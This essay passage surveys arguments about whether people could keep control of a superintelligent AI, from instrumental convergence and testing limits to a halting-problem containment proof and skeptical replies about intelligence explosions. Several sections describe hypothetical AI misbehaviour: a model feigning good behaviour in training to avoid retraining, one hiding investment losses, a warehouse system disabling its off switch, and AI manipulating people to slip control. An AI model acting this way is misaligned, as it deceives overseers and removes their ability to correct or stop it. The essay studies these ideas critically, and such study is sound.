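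Rudnick discusses a parasitic fungus that makes an infected ant climb and bite down on a leaf, then grows out of the ant's body and infects others. A study he cites found the fungus in the ants' muscles but not in their brains, so it seems to move the ant without changing what the ant wants. The case matters to Rudnick because he claims that it is logically impossible for people to control a superintelligence. He reasons that anyone who can limit what a superintelligence does must be at least as intelligent as it is, and a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human.

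Rudnick avoids the counterexample by applying his rule only to superintelligences, which excludes ants. But nobody has built a superintelligence, so no known case can support or refute the rule. The definition of superintelligence also covers only how well a system thinks, not what it can affect. A superintelligent program on a computer with no power would still meet the definition, and anyone could control it by leaving the computer off.

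The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave more animal examples in a talk that made fun of worries about superintelligence. One was the Australian army's attempt in the 1930s to massacre emus, most of which escaped. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, answers that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Rats are still plentiful, but neither they nor the emus ever controlled people. They survived by keeping out of the way, and if humans survived that way, they would already have lost control.

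### Seeing further ahead

Overseers control a system largely by imagining what it might do and putting safeguards in the way. If the system predicts its overseers better than they predict it, it can look for an action they did not imagine. In a *New York Times* article that The Lowdown Blog (2019) excerpted, Russell was concerned about machines that draw on more information than people can and look further into the future. He dismissed the film plot in which a robot becomes conscious and decides to hate people. Overseers of a machine that out-predicts them would be like a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster. The beginner can be almost certain that he will lose, but he cannot prepare for the winning moves because he cannot predict them.

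Foresight decides a chess game because both players start with the same pieces and neither may change the rules, though a beginner could still stop playing. In a conflict with an AI system, people would start with control of the buildings, the power supply and the police. How much the system's foresight would help it against these depends on what it can reach, and Cegłowski doubted that it could reach much. He pointed out that Stephen Hawking was far more intelligent than a cat but could not have made a cat do anything.

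MIRI replies that people are easier to influence than cats. People respond to reasons, money and threats, all of which can be sent as text. Software with an internet connection could trade shares, hire freelancers, rent computers and copy its own code to them, and it could pay somebody to put the cat in its carrier. The reply convincingly answers the claim that an AI would need a body, but it doesn't establish that persuasion would work on people who expected it and had agreed not to act alone.

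Better prediction threatens control only when the system is pursuing something that its overseers would stop if they saw it coming. The goal need not be hostile, but it has to conflict with what they want. Without that conflict, better prediction does no damage and may be welcome, as when a good doctor can predict her patients' behavior better than they can.

### Why good behaviour in a test proves little

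It is hard to discover any such conflict by testing the system first. Cotra explained why with an invented object, the "thneeb". Suppose every thneeb in a set of training pictures is red and has the same shape. A network could learn to recognise the colour or the shape, and either rule would give perfect answers in training. People usually expect the shape to matter, but researchers have found that networks tend to learn the colour. Nobody can tell which rule a network has learned until it is shown a red object of the wrong shape.

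She then described how the same thing might happen with goals. In her example, developers train a model to design medicines. Early in training, learning more physics and chemistry nearly always improves its designs, so it comes to value that knowledge for its own sake. Later it learns that it is a model in training and that its developers want something else from it. If it openly pursued physics, they would retrain it. So it designs medicines as helpfully as it can, and its record looks exactly like a Saint's, until it is out of their reach and turns to physics.

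A Sycophant could be dangerous even without a secret like this Schemer's. Cotra imagined a model that earns approval by making money for its customers and learns to invest their money in Ponzi schemes because the reported returns look excellent. If the customers found out and gave it lower ratings, it might become honest, or it might learn to hide the losses better.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the problem of testing central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. In an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they ask the reader to imagine making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. As a precaution, Bob first serves as mock dictator of a town. He behaves well, but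 the townspeople are watching and could beat him up, so the trial reveals little about what he would do with an army.

Developers could test an AI system by trying to fool it into thinking it had a real chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system that could be fooled this way is not the system that matters. Good results would carry over to a more capable successor only if the developers had a sound theory of how minds change as they become more intelligent, and nobody could have tested that theory on a superintelligence.

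Passing a test can be weak evidence that a model is a Saint. Suppose that one model in ten is a Schemer and the rest are Saints, and that every Saint and nine in ten Schemers pass the test. About 9 percent of the models that pass are then Schemers, barely fewer than the 10 percent before the test. But a pass isn't evidence of scheming either, and the starting figure of one in ten needs separate support.

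Cotra reports that researchers disagree mostly about that figure. Optimists expect that a model rewarded for honest answers where people can check them will usually give honest answers elsewhere too. They also doubt that models will form long-term goals. Pessimists think long-term goals are a simple way to do well at many difficult tasks, and that training will therefore tend to produce them. Cotra says both sides rely heavily on intuitions they find hard to put into words.

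### A reason to stay switched on

According to Fortune, Hinton said at the Las Vegas conference that any intelligent AI agent would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. This tendency is called instrumental convergence. MIRI argues that a system will achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running than if it stops.

Suppose a system running a warehouse has the sole goal of filling as many orders as possible. Tomorrow it will fill 1,000 orders if it stays on and none if somebody switches it off, and there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will. On average, it would fill 900. If it could disable the switch in the time it takes to fill 20 orders, it would fill 980, so it would disable the switch. It would do this without any fear of death, hostility toward the staff, or programming to protect itself.

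Now suppose that the staff would notice the tampering half the time and shut the system down at once. Tampering then gives an expected 490 orders, and the system leaves the switch alone. So the same goal leads the system to obey unless resistance would probably succeed. A less capable system may never have a reason to resist, so its good record is weak evidence of what a more capable one would do. AI and Faith quotes Russell making a related point about the usual way of building AI. While machines were stupid and could affect very little, someone who gave one the wrong objective could generally switch it off, correct the mistake and try again.

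The calculation assumes that the system plans ahead, knows about the switch and doesn't value letting people use it. Russell tries to remove the last assumption by making the machine unsure what people want. Cegłowski attacked the first with a story about a roommate, the most intelligent person he had ever met, who spent his time smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*. MIRI agreed that people don't relentlessly maximise anything, and saw this as a hopeful sign that engineers could build AI with limited ambitions. But it argued that maximisation is easier to specify than laziness, and that companies can make more money from systems that solve more problems.

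Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, questions whether the AI's goals would be beyond anyone's control. It argues that training produces only an engine for making predictions, and that engineers then design the software that turns those predictions into actions, which they can also limit. This distinction is useful if training stops at prediction, but much less so for a model that developers have also trained by rewarding it for completing long tasks.

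The outcome can be bad even if the system's goals are not hostile. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AI systems do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. This requires the systems to be powerful enough to take the resources, and instrumental convergence shows only that they would have a motive to do so.

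### Speed and numbers

Part of that power could come from being fast and numerous. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. This does not mean that an AI system thinks ten million times as fast as a person, because a model needs an enormous number of switchings to produce a single word. MIRI's better evidence is the performance of finished systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which went from no knowledge of Go to playing better than any human in three days.

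Engineers can also copy a trained model onto as many machines as they own, whereas a human expert can pass on expertise only through years of teaching. MIRI's reply to Cegłowski compares a server farm to villages of Einsteins, each of whom immediately learns whatever any other has discovered. It also estimates that an AI doctor trained on one year of records from Britain's National Health Service would gain the equivalent of 50,000 years of medical practice. Copies could cooperate too, which partly answers the objection that human power comes from cooperation and not from individual brains. An essay on Cold Takes argues that people would be in trouble even if the AI systems working together to overthrow them had only human-like skills in research and planning.

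Speed can defeat control even when a system has no goals of its own, as with Wiener's bottle factory, whose owner learns too late that he should have stopped it. But people don't always have to react in person. Trading programs are much too fast for people to supervise, so stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. Such a rule works as quickly as the programs do, though only against dangers that somebody foresaw. The physical world also slows things down. A system that designed a new factory in a second would still have to wait for the concrete to set. Large AI models also need data centres, which are hard to hide.

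### Handing over decisions

People could also lose control by giving it away. The research group AI Impacts set this out in five steps in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, where "x-risk" is short for existential risk:

1. AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore hand most decisions to AI systems wherever competence matters.
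3. AI systems will often be able to take other decisions that nobody gave them, because they can manipulate the situation.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. If people do not control the future, it will be bad by human standards.

Step 2 doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions. A company whose managers insist on understanding every decision will lose business to a rival that lets a better system decide. Refusing to delegate could also do great harm. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer illustrates this by imagining human societies that serve ants and do only what the ants would want. In one of them, the people never develop a theory of infectious disease. When a serious disease arrives, they don't know what to do, although they could have kept it from spreading if they had spent some time learning about the world. People who kept a superintelligence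 within the limits of their own understanding might suffer in a similar way.

The main counterargument, which AI Impacts itself raises, is that people already own software far superior to them at particular tasks and do not seem to have lost any power to it. A driver who follows a navigation program's directions, for example, still chooses the destination. The reply is that people may eventually lose control over the goals as well. AI Impacts quotes Christiano, who wrote in 2014 that people would find it harder to control events directly once machines did nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines. The essay Keep The Future Human adds that people's understanding could decline as they came to rely on systems they cannot follow. If so, they might keep the right to set goals but know too little to choose sensible ones.

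Step 4 still draws its conclusion too quickly. A monarch can leave nearly every decision to her ministers and remain in control if she can dismiss them. Likewise, people remain in control if they could take decisions back from AI with consequences they would accept, and the number of decisions they have delegated is only a rough guide to whether they could. If an AI system managed a country's food supply and nobody remembered how to do it by hand, people could lose control even if the system never resisted them, because the government would have every legal power to switch it off but never dare to.

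Step 3 is a different kind of claim because it requires a system to seek decisions that nobody has offered it, as instrumental convergence suggests it might. The argument does not need step 3, since delegation alone could lead to step 4. Step 5 repeats the harm premise, which does not follow from loss of control alone.

### Only one attempt

People regularly lose control of new technologies for a while and then regain it. Boilers exploded until engineers learned how to build safer ones. Defenders of the argument think people could not learn this way with artificial superintelligence (ASI), because the first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) makes this case with examples from space travel and war.

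One is Viking 1, which NASA landed on Mars in the 1970s. Its engineers knew they could never repair it in person, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, after six years on the surface, they sent it an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Radio updates were their only way to correct mistakes, and a mistake in one update left them unable to fix it with another. An off switch for a superintelligence could fail in the same way.

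The Mars Observer illustrates the limits of testing. NASA lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapour had leaked past a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those eleven months. Yudkowsky's third example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications built before the Second World War. French commanders thought a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to respond. The Germans got through faster, and France fell before it could apply the lesson.

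Having only one attempt doesn't mean that it will probably fail. Viking 1 was NASA's first try at landing on Mars, and it landed safely. Yudkowsky argues that NASA came close even when it failed because its engineers understood the relevant physics, and he thinks AI companies have nothing comparable. He and Soares do not call success impossible, and they say engineers with strong theories occasionally get such things right the first time. MIRI's prediction is also conditional, since it expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods".

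The dispute therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from failures of weaker systems, which people survive, and how much of what they learn will still hold for stronger ones. The examples don't resolve this. A review in Lawfare judges the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven and lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Yudkowsky's case requires the first serious takeover attempt to succeed. If a moderately capable system tried and failed, people could learn from the disaster, as they could from a boiler explosion.

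### The proof from the halting problem

These mechanisms are all matters of degree, but *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) claims that total containment is impossible because of limits on what any computer can compute. The proof builds on a result about the halting problem that Turing published in the 1930s. He proved that no procedure can take *any* program, together with its input, and always answer correctly whether it will finish or run for ever.

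Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect test for harm would be such a procedure.

1. Suppose that there is a perfect harm test. It takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running the program on that input will harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. Somebody wants to know whether T will finish when it runs on I.
3. Write a new program called HaltHarm. It runs T on I, cut off from the outside world so that this part cannot hurt anyone. If T finishes, HaltHarm then runs a routine that does harm people.
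4. If T finishes, HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never gets there. So HaltHarm does harm exactly when T finishes.
5. Apply the harm test to HaltHarm. In symbols, Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true if and only if T finishes on I.
6. The harm test has now answered the question about T, and it would do so for every T and every I. Turing proved that nothing can do that, so there is no perfect harm test.

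Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable if some strategy stops it from acting when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. They assume that it must be able to run any program, because people will give it arbitrarily complex problems. If so, no single method could contain it in every case.

The proof is valid, but it establishes much less than the paper's title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, points out that the core of the proof is a theorem Henry Rice proved in 1953, which concerns *arbitrary* programs. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially if they wrote it to be easy to check, just as people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. For example, a program that prints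 "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They said that formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence dealing with epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in that way. CSER answered that engineers could build an AI that surpassed people at everything people do without letting it run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but people choose what to work out for reasons, and nobody calls them unpredictable in principle because of this ability.

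The definition of containment also requires the test to stop every harmful program and let every harmless one run, and only the combination is impossible. A checker that blocked whatever it could not prove safe would stop every harmful program. It would also block some harmless ones, which might be acceptable. A time limit changes the problem too. No method can always tell whether a program will *ever* reach a harmful routine, but running it in isolation for a billion steps shows whether it does so within that limit. The hard part in practice would be simulating the world the program acts on, which is a separate problem from the one the theorem covers.

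Alfonseca and colleagues compared containment with another unsolvable problem, identifying "busy beavers", which are very simple programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. They reported that nobody had yet settled the case of programs with five internal states. No general method can exist, but after years of close study, an online collaboration settled this case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

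The proof does not depend on intelligence and applies equally to a spreadsheet program, as Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledged. They wrote that nobody can prove that opening a phone app will not set off events that end in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubted that anyone could be as confident about a superintelligence, because systems that learn are harder to predict. CSER agreed that complex programs can have dangerous unintended consequences. The doubt is sensible, but it rests on how engineers build AI, not on the halting problem. Developers now produce models by training and understand little of what goes on inside them, so the possibility of a checkable superintelligence is reassuring only if somebody builds one.

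### Whether control has to be perfect

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the broadest claim of impossibility. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he described the control problem as how people can benefit from something more intelligent than they are while keeping safe control of it, and he concluded that it has no solution. He wrote that people can at best make AI safer, never 100 percent safe, and he considered that insufficient when human existence is at stake.

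Yampolskiy started with the burden of proof. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they spend years on it, but he knew of no proof, or even rigorous argument, that the control problem can be solved. This is a fair complaint about the field, but it doesn't follow that the problem is unsolvable. Yampolskiy himself quotes Yudkowsky warning against that inference. Yudkowsky wrote that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, and a single success would refute it. He also said that when he called something impossible, he only meant that he could see no way to do it, whereas Yampolskiy wanted to establish impossibility in the mathematical sense.

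Yampolskiy concentrated on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself to become more capable. He reasoned that if people could control that, they could control anything easier. But failing to control the hardest system would not mean they would fail with the others. He accepted that anyone can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses, and he left the cases in between for later work. He thought technical progress would eventually force people to face the worst case, but that prediction would be false if they chose to stop at systems that do not rewrite themselves.

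Most of Yampolskiy's conclusion depends on his standard for safety. He wrote that with existential dangers "there is no such thing as partial safety". Taken literally, this is wrong, because a 1 percent chance of extinction is far better than a 50 percent chance. He may mean that even 1 percent is too much to accept. Many people would agree, but that is a judgement about which risks are worth taking, and a proof about computers can't settle it. Humanity has lived with the risk of nuclear weapons since 1945, for example, without anything close to a guarantee of safety.

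A better reason for his strictness is that control has to last. Even a small yearly risk makes eventual failure almost certain if it stays constant, as Cappelen and colleagues' figures for oversight showed. But if the chance of losing control were 1 percent in the first year and halved every year after that, the total chance of ever losing it would be just under 2 percent. The total stays small only if safeguards improve faster than the systems become more dangerous. Yampolskiy has not proved this impossible, and nobody has shown how to do it with a system that redesigns itself.

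His argument is stronger when it is about who bears the burden of proof. A company that proposed to build a superintelligence would be imposing the risk on everyone, so people could reasonably ask it to show that it could keep control, without first having to prove that control is impossible.

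## The case that superintelligence will not arrive

These arguments about control would not matter if nobody ever built a superintelligence. People who think nobody will build one give four reasons. Some say that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Others say that machines cannot have general intelligence, that progress will reach a limit or become very slow, or that today's methods will not produce superintelligence. Because the superintelligence premise doesn't include a date, a reason must hold permanently to defeat the argument, and one that holds only for now would postpone it.

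### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, that intelligence is not a single quantity, so it is meaningless to call a machine smarter than humans. He rejects the common picture of a ladder with mice near the bottom, humans further up and AI climbing past them, because nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in order on it. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly thinks a mind is a bundle of separate abilities, and that engineers can improve some only by weakening others. He expects AI systems to surpass people in many ways, but no single system to do everything better.

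Russell answered in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that a machine could exceed people in every ability that matters. That comparison doesn't require measuring different abilities on a common scale. If one pupil is better at mathematics and another at French, there may be no fact about which is cleverer, but a third who beats both in every subject is ahead of both. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence likewise compares a machine with people one field at a time.

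Russell thinks even this concedes too much to Kelly. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them. Kelly himself also calls some minds greater than others. His list of possible future minds includes one "capable of creating a greater mind that can create a yet greater mind", which describes Good's intelligence explosion.

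*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes a position between the two. It rejects any single measure of intelligence but keeps the idea of general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. On this view, AI will probably combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. Such a system might fail at too many tasks to ever qualify as a superintelligence, but it could still be better than people at the tasks that matter for escaping control.

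François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, made a related objection in a 2017 essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that "Intelligence is situational". A brain works as part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and Chollet thought that people's surroundings currently limit them more than their brains do. He was right that surroundings matter, since people with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without science. But a chimpanzee raised in a human home never learns to read, so the brain matters too. Developers also give AI models a large part of human culture by training them on human writing.

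The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the point about culture further in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They argue that the power to change one's environment is what matters, that people have gained this power mostly through tools, and that AI is another tool. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

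Their own example of chess shows the difficulty with this. They accept that a person playing with a chess program can hardly do better than follow its advice. If most work were like that, people with AI would be as capable as the AI, but only because they did what it recommended, and they could not tell when its advice was bad. So the comparison is reassuring only if people usually have something to add, and a definition cannot settle whether they do.

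### Whether a machine could have general intelligence

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that machines with human-level general intelligence are mathematically impossible. They regard human intelligence as the product of a complex system, the brain and body, which no mathematical model can describe accurately enough to reproduce its behavior. Because computers can run only mathematical models, Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no computer can match human intelligence.

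This may show that engineers cannot copy a brain exactly, but they might not need to. Aircraft fly faster than pigeons, even though nobody can predict a particular pigeon's path. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that conversation and social life are complex systems too, so a machine would have to cope with something it could not model. But people cope with both, and they cannot model them precisely either.

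The physicist Roger Penrose, like the philosopher J. R. Lucas before him, based his objection on a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for basic arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so her mind cannot be following those rules. Since this applies to any such set of rules, they concluded that no computer program could do everything a mathematician does.

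The usual reply is that the mathematician knows the statement is true only if she knows that the rules are consistent. She may know this about a short list of axioms, but a program describing her whole brain would be too complicated for her to check. She might not even be consistent herself, since mathematicians make mistakes.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a different reply in *The Singularity* (2010). He observed that Penrose still considers the brain a physical mechanism, one that relies on quantum processes no algorithm can imitate. If Penrose is right, engineers could in principle build a machine that uses the same processes. It might not be a computer in the ordinary sense, but the argument from superintelligence does not require one.

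Chalmers also set aside John Searle's objection that a perfect imitation of a mind might not understand anything. He measured intelligence entirely by behaviour, because a system that behaves superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it is conscious. That is the right measure for an argument about control, since a machine that disabled its off switch would be just as dangerous if it understood nothing.

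Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. This argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck or a history too complex to repeat. He also left open the possibility that something nonphysical affects how people behave and that no machine could reproduce it, though he saw little evidence for this.

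Kelly argues that very human-like thought requires material much like brain tissue, and that it is then cheaper to have a child. Even if he is right, a machine could surpass people without thinking as they do. Russell criticised a report by AI100, a long-running study of AI, for saying that superhuman robots were probably not "even possible". He said it gave no evidence, and asked what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

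### Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

A machine might match human intelligence and then improve no further. Kelly asks why human intelligence could not already be the maximum. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the limit. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through the birth canal, but a data centre has neither restriction. Cegłowski, who mocks the fear of superintelligence later in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), wrote that someone who saw a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought nothing could go faster, but evolution had no direct way to make a motorcycle. He added that the limit on intelligence might be twice the human level or sixty thousand times it, and that nobody knows how to find out.

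Chalmers set out a formal argument that AI would go far beyond people. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
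4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers qualified every line of his argument with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. He was also cautious about dates, taking "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

He supported line 2 with the concept of an extendible method, which engineers can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, he noted, because better sex does not produce cleverer babies. Copying a brain is not clearly extendible either, since a more exact copy would not be cleverer. But machine learning probably is, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

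Line 3 depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can build one at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 such steps, the latest machine would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first one.

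Chalmers's argument can avoid Kelly's objection because it does not need a general measure of intelligence. It can rest on a single ability, such as programming, if three conditions hold. People must be able to create a better programmer than themselves, better programmers must be able to create still better ones, and some other ability that matters, such as scientific reasoning, must improve along with programming. The last condition could fail, since a system might become ever better at programming without becoming much better at persuading governments.

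Chalmers considered the proportionality thesis the most promising place to attack the argument. If a gain of 10 percent is followed by 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, the total never reaches 22 percent, however many generations there are. The computer scientist Toby Walsh similarly argued in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that a system can improve itself infinitely often without ever doubling its intelligence, if each improvement is half the size of the last. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that nobody had concentrated on this thesis.

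### Thorstad on diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argued against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He granted for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence, but disputed the growth that is supposed to follow.

Thorstad objected first that Chalmers gave little evidence. Chalmers had pointed to Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person but helped to create the computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replied that this single case comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that progress will continue at that rate. He also argued that Chalmers confused intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's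 contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer.

Walsh had also complained that advocates confuse being good at a task with being able to get better at it. Yampolskiy answered in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that Chalmers openly assumes a connection between the two. That is a fair defence of Chalmers's honesty, but it is not a reason to accept the assumption.

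Thorstad himself argues that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but each doubling took eighteen times as much research effort by the end of that period as at the start. Thorstad expects AIs that do research to meet the same problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject, whoever studies it.

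One slow step can also hold back a whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. New chips require mines, factories and electricity, and many scientific questions require experiments. Kelly calls the belief that thought alone could replace these experiments "thinkism". He argues that no system could discover how cells age just by reading what biologists have already written. These are good reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion that takes days, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

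*Superintelligence is a free lunch*, from The Intrinsic Perspective, quotes a more direct objection by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. Plenty of people have IQs of 130 or 160, he wrote, but none of them has been able to raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100. The comparison is weak because nobody can edit a brain the way engineers edit software. People have repeatedly improved chess programs, including ones that could already beat them.

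Thorstad also reported studies in which exponential increases in computing power led at best to linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. A modern chip has 33 million times as many transistors as one from 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. So exponential growth in intelligence might need faster-than-exponential growth in computing power.

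This evidence depends more on the choice of scale than Thorstad allows. In the chess rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above, about a hundred times as much. So if a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly while the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows exponentially. Chalmers had already noted that his argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it.

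In Bostrom's model, the rate at which intelligence grows is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement needs. Suppose the system does all the work itself, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, *I*, and that it starts by improving at 10 percent a year. How fast it improves after that depends on how recalcitrance changes.

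| Recalcitrance as *I* rises | Growth rate | Time to reach 100 times the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | proportional to *I*² | 9.9 years, and infinite after 10 |
| Stays the same | proportional to *I* | 46 years |
| Rises as *I* | constant | 990 years |
| Rises as *I*² | proportional to 1/*I* | about 50,000 years |

Bostrom supported the top row with the history of computing. He supposed that capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that improvements were getting easier. Thorstad replied that effort had risen enormously, so improvements had been getting harder, and that intelligence had not doubled each time hardware did. Thorstad is clearly right on this point. He also warned against extending a curve indefinitely. A famous model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. The actual population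 is a little over eight billion.

But none of the four rows has a ceiling. Diminishing returns can stop progress at a fixed level, as in Walsh's example, or merely slow it. Gains of one unit, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on keep shrinking, but their total eventually passes any number, although it takes more than 12,000 of them to reach ten units. Thorstad's evidence does not establish a delay so long, such as 50,000 years, that superintelligence would for practical purposes never arrive. He accepted that diminishing returns may be no serious threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A machine could greatly exceed the best humans without being as far above them as they are above mice.

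Thorstad's paper seriously weakens the prediction of a sudden explosion, but it does much less to weaken the claim that superintelligence may realistically arrive. He argued only that defenders of the explosion have not met their burden of proof, not that such growth is physically impossible.

### Tasks with little room for improvement

There may be a limit to how well some tasks can be done, even if there is no limit to intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can "blow past human performance" in many real-world cognitive tasks, as it has done in chess. They argue that people lose to computers at chess largely because they calculate too slowly, and that speed matters much less in most other work. In many areas chance limits how well anyone can do, and they think people are already close to that limit.

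They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", "particularly" teams of humans and "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They make the same prediction about "the task of persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They add that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poorly calibrated forecasts or limited patience.

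Chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A correct forecast of 0.7 will score 0.21 on average, and an overconfident forecast of 0.9 will average 0.25. If the chance really is 70 percent, no amount of intelligence can get the average below 0.21.

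But the limit depends on what the forecaster knows. A system with data from every local newspaper might correctly rate this event as nearly certain and score far better. The next day's storm looked like chance to people without weather models. Nobody knows how much of the error in political forecasts comes from real chance rather than ignorance, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people are already near the limit is a guess. Poor calibration also may not be minor, since it accounts for the whole difference between 0.21 and 0.25 in this example.

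*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be false. Evidence that AI changes people's opinions would not be enough to refute the prediction about persuasion, because a system could win every debate and still fail to persuade a guard to open a locked door. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise tests in which people only say whether they believe something, or give away a £20 bonus that many might have donated anyway.

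Even if both predictions hold, machines could still have large advantages over people in science, programming or hacking. Small advantages can also accumulate. A casino keeps less than 6 percent of what people bet at roulette, and that is enough to make it rich. But if most important tasks had low ceilings on performance, no machine could greatly exceed people in nearly all of them, and superintelligence would be impossible by definition.

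Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. Their essay describes what they consider the median outcome, in which the economic effects take decades because people and organisations change slowly. Electricity took nearly forty years after Edison's first power station to show up clearly in productivity figures, because owners had to redesign their factories first. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about how soon AI will transform society could be right even if a laboratory built a superintelligence much earlier.

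### Not with present methods, or not soon

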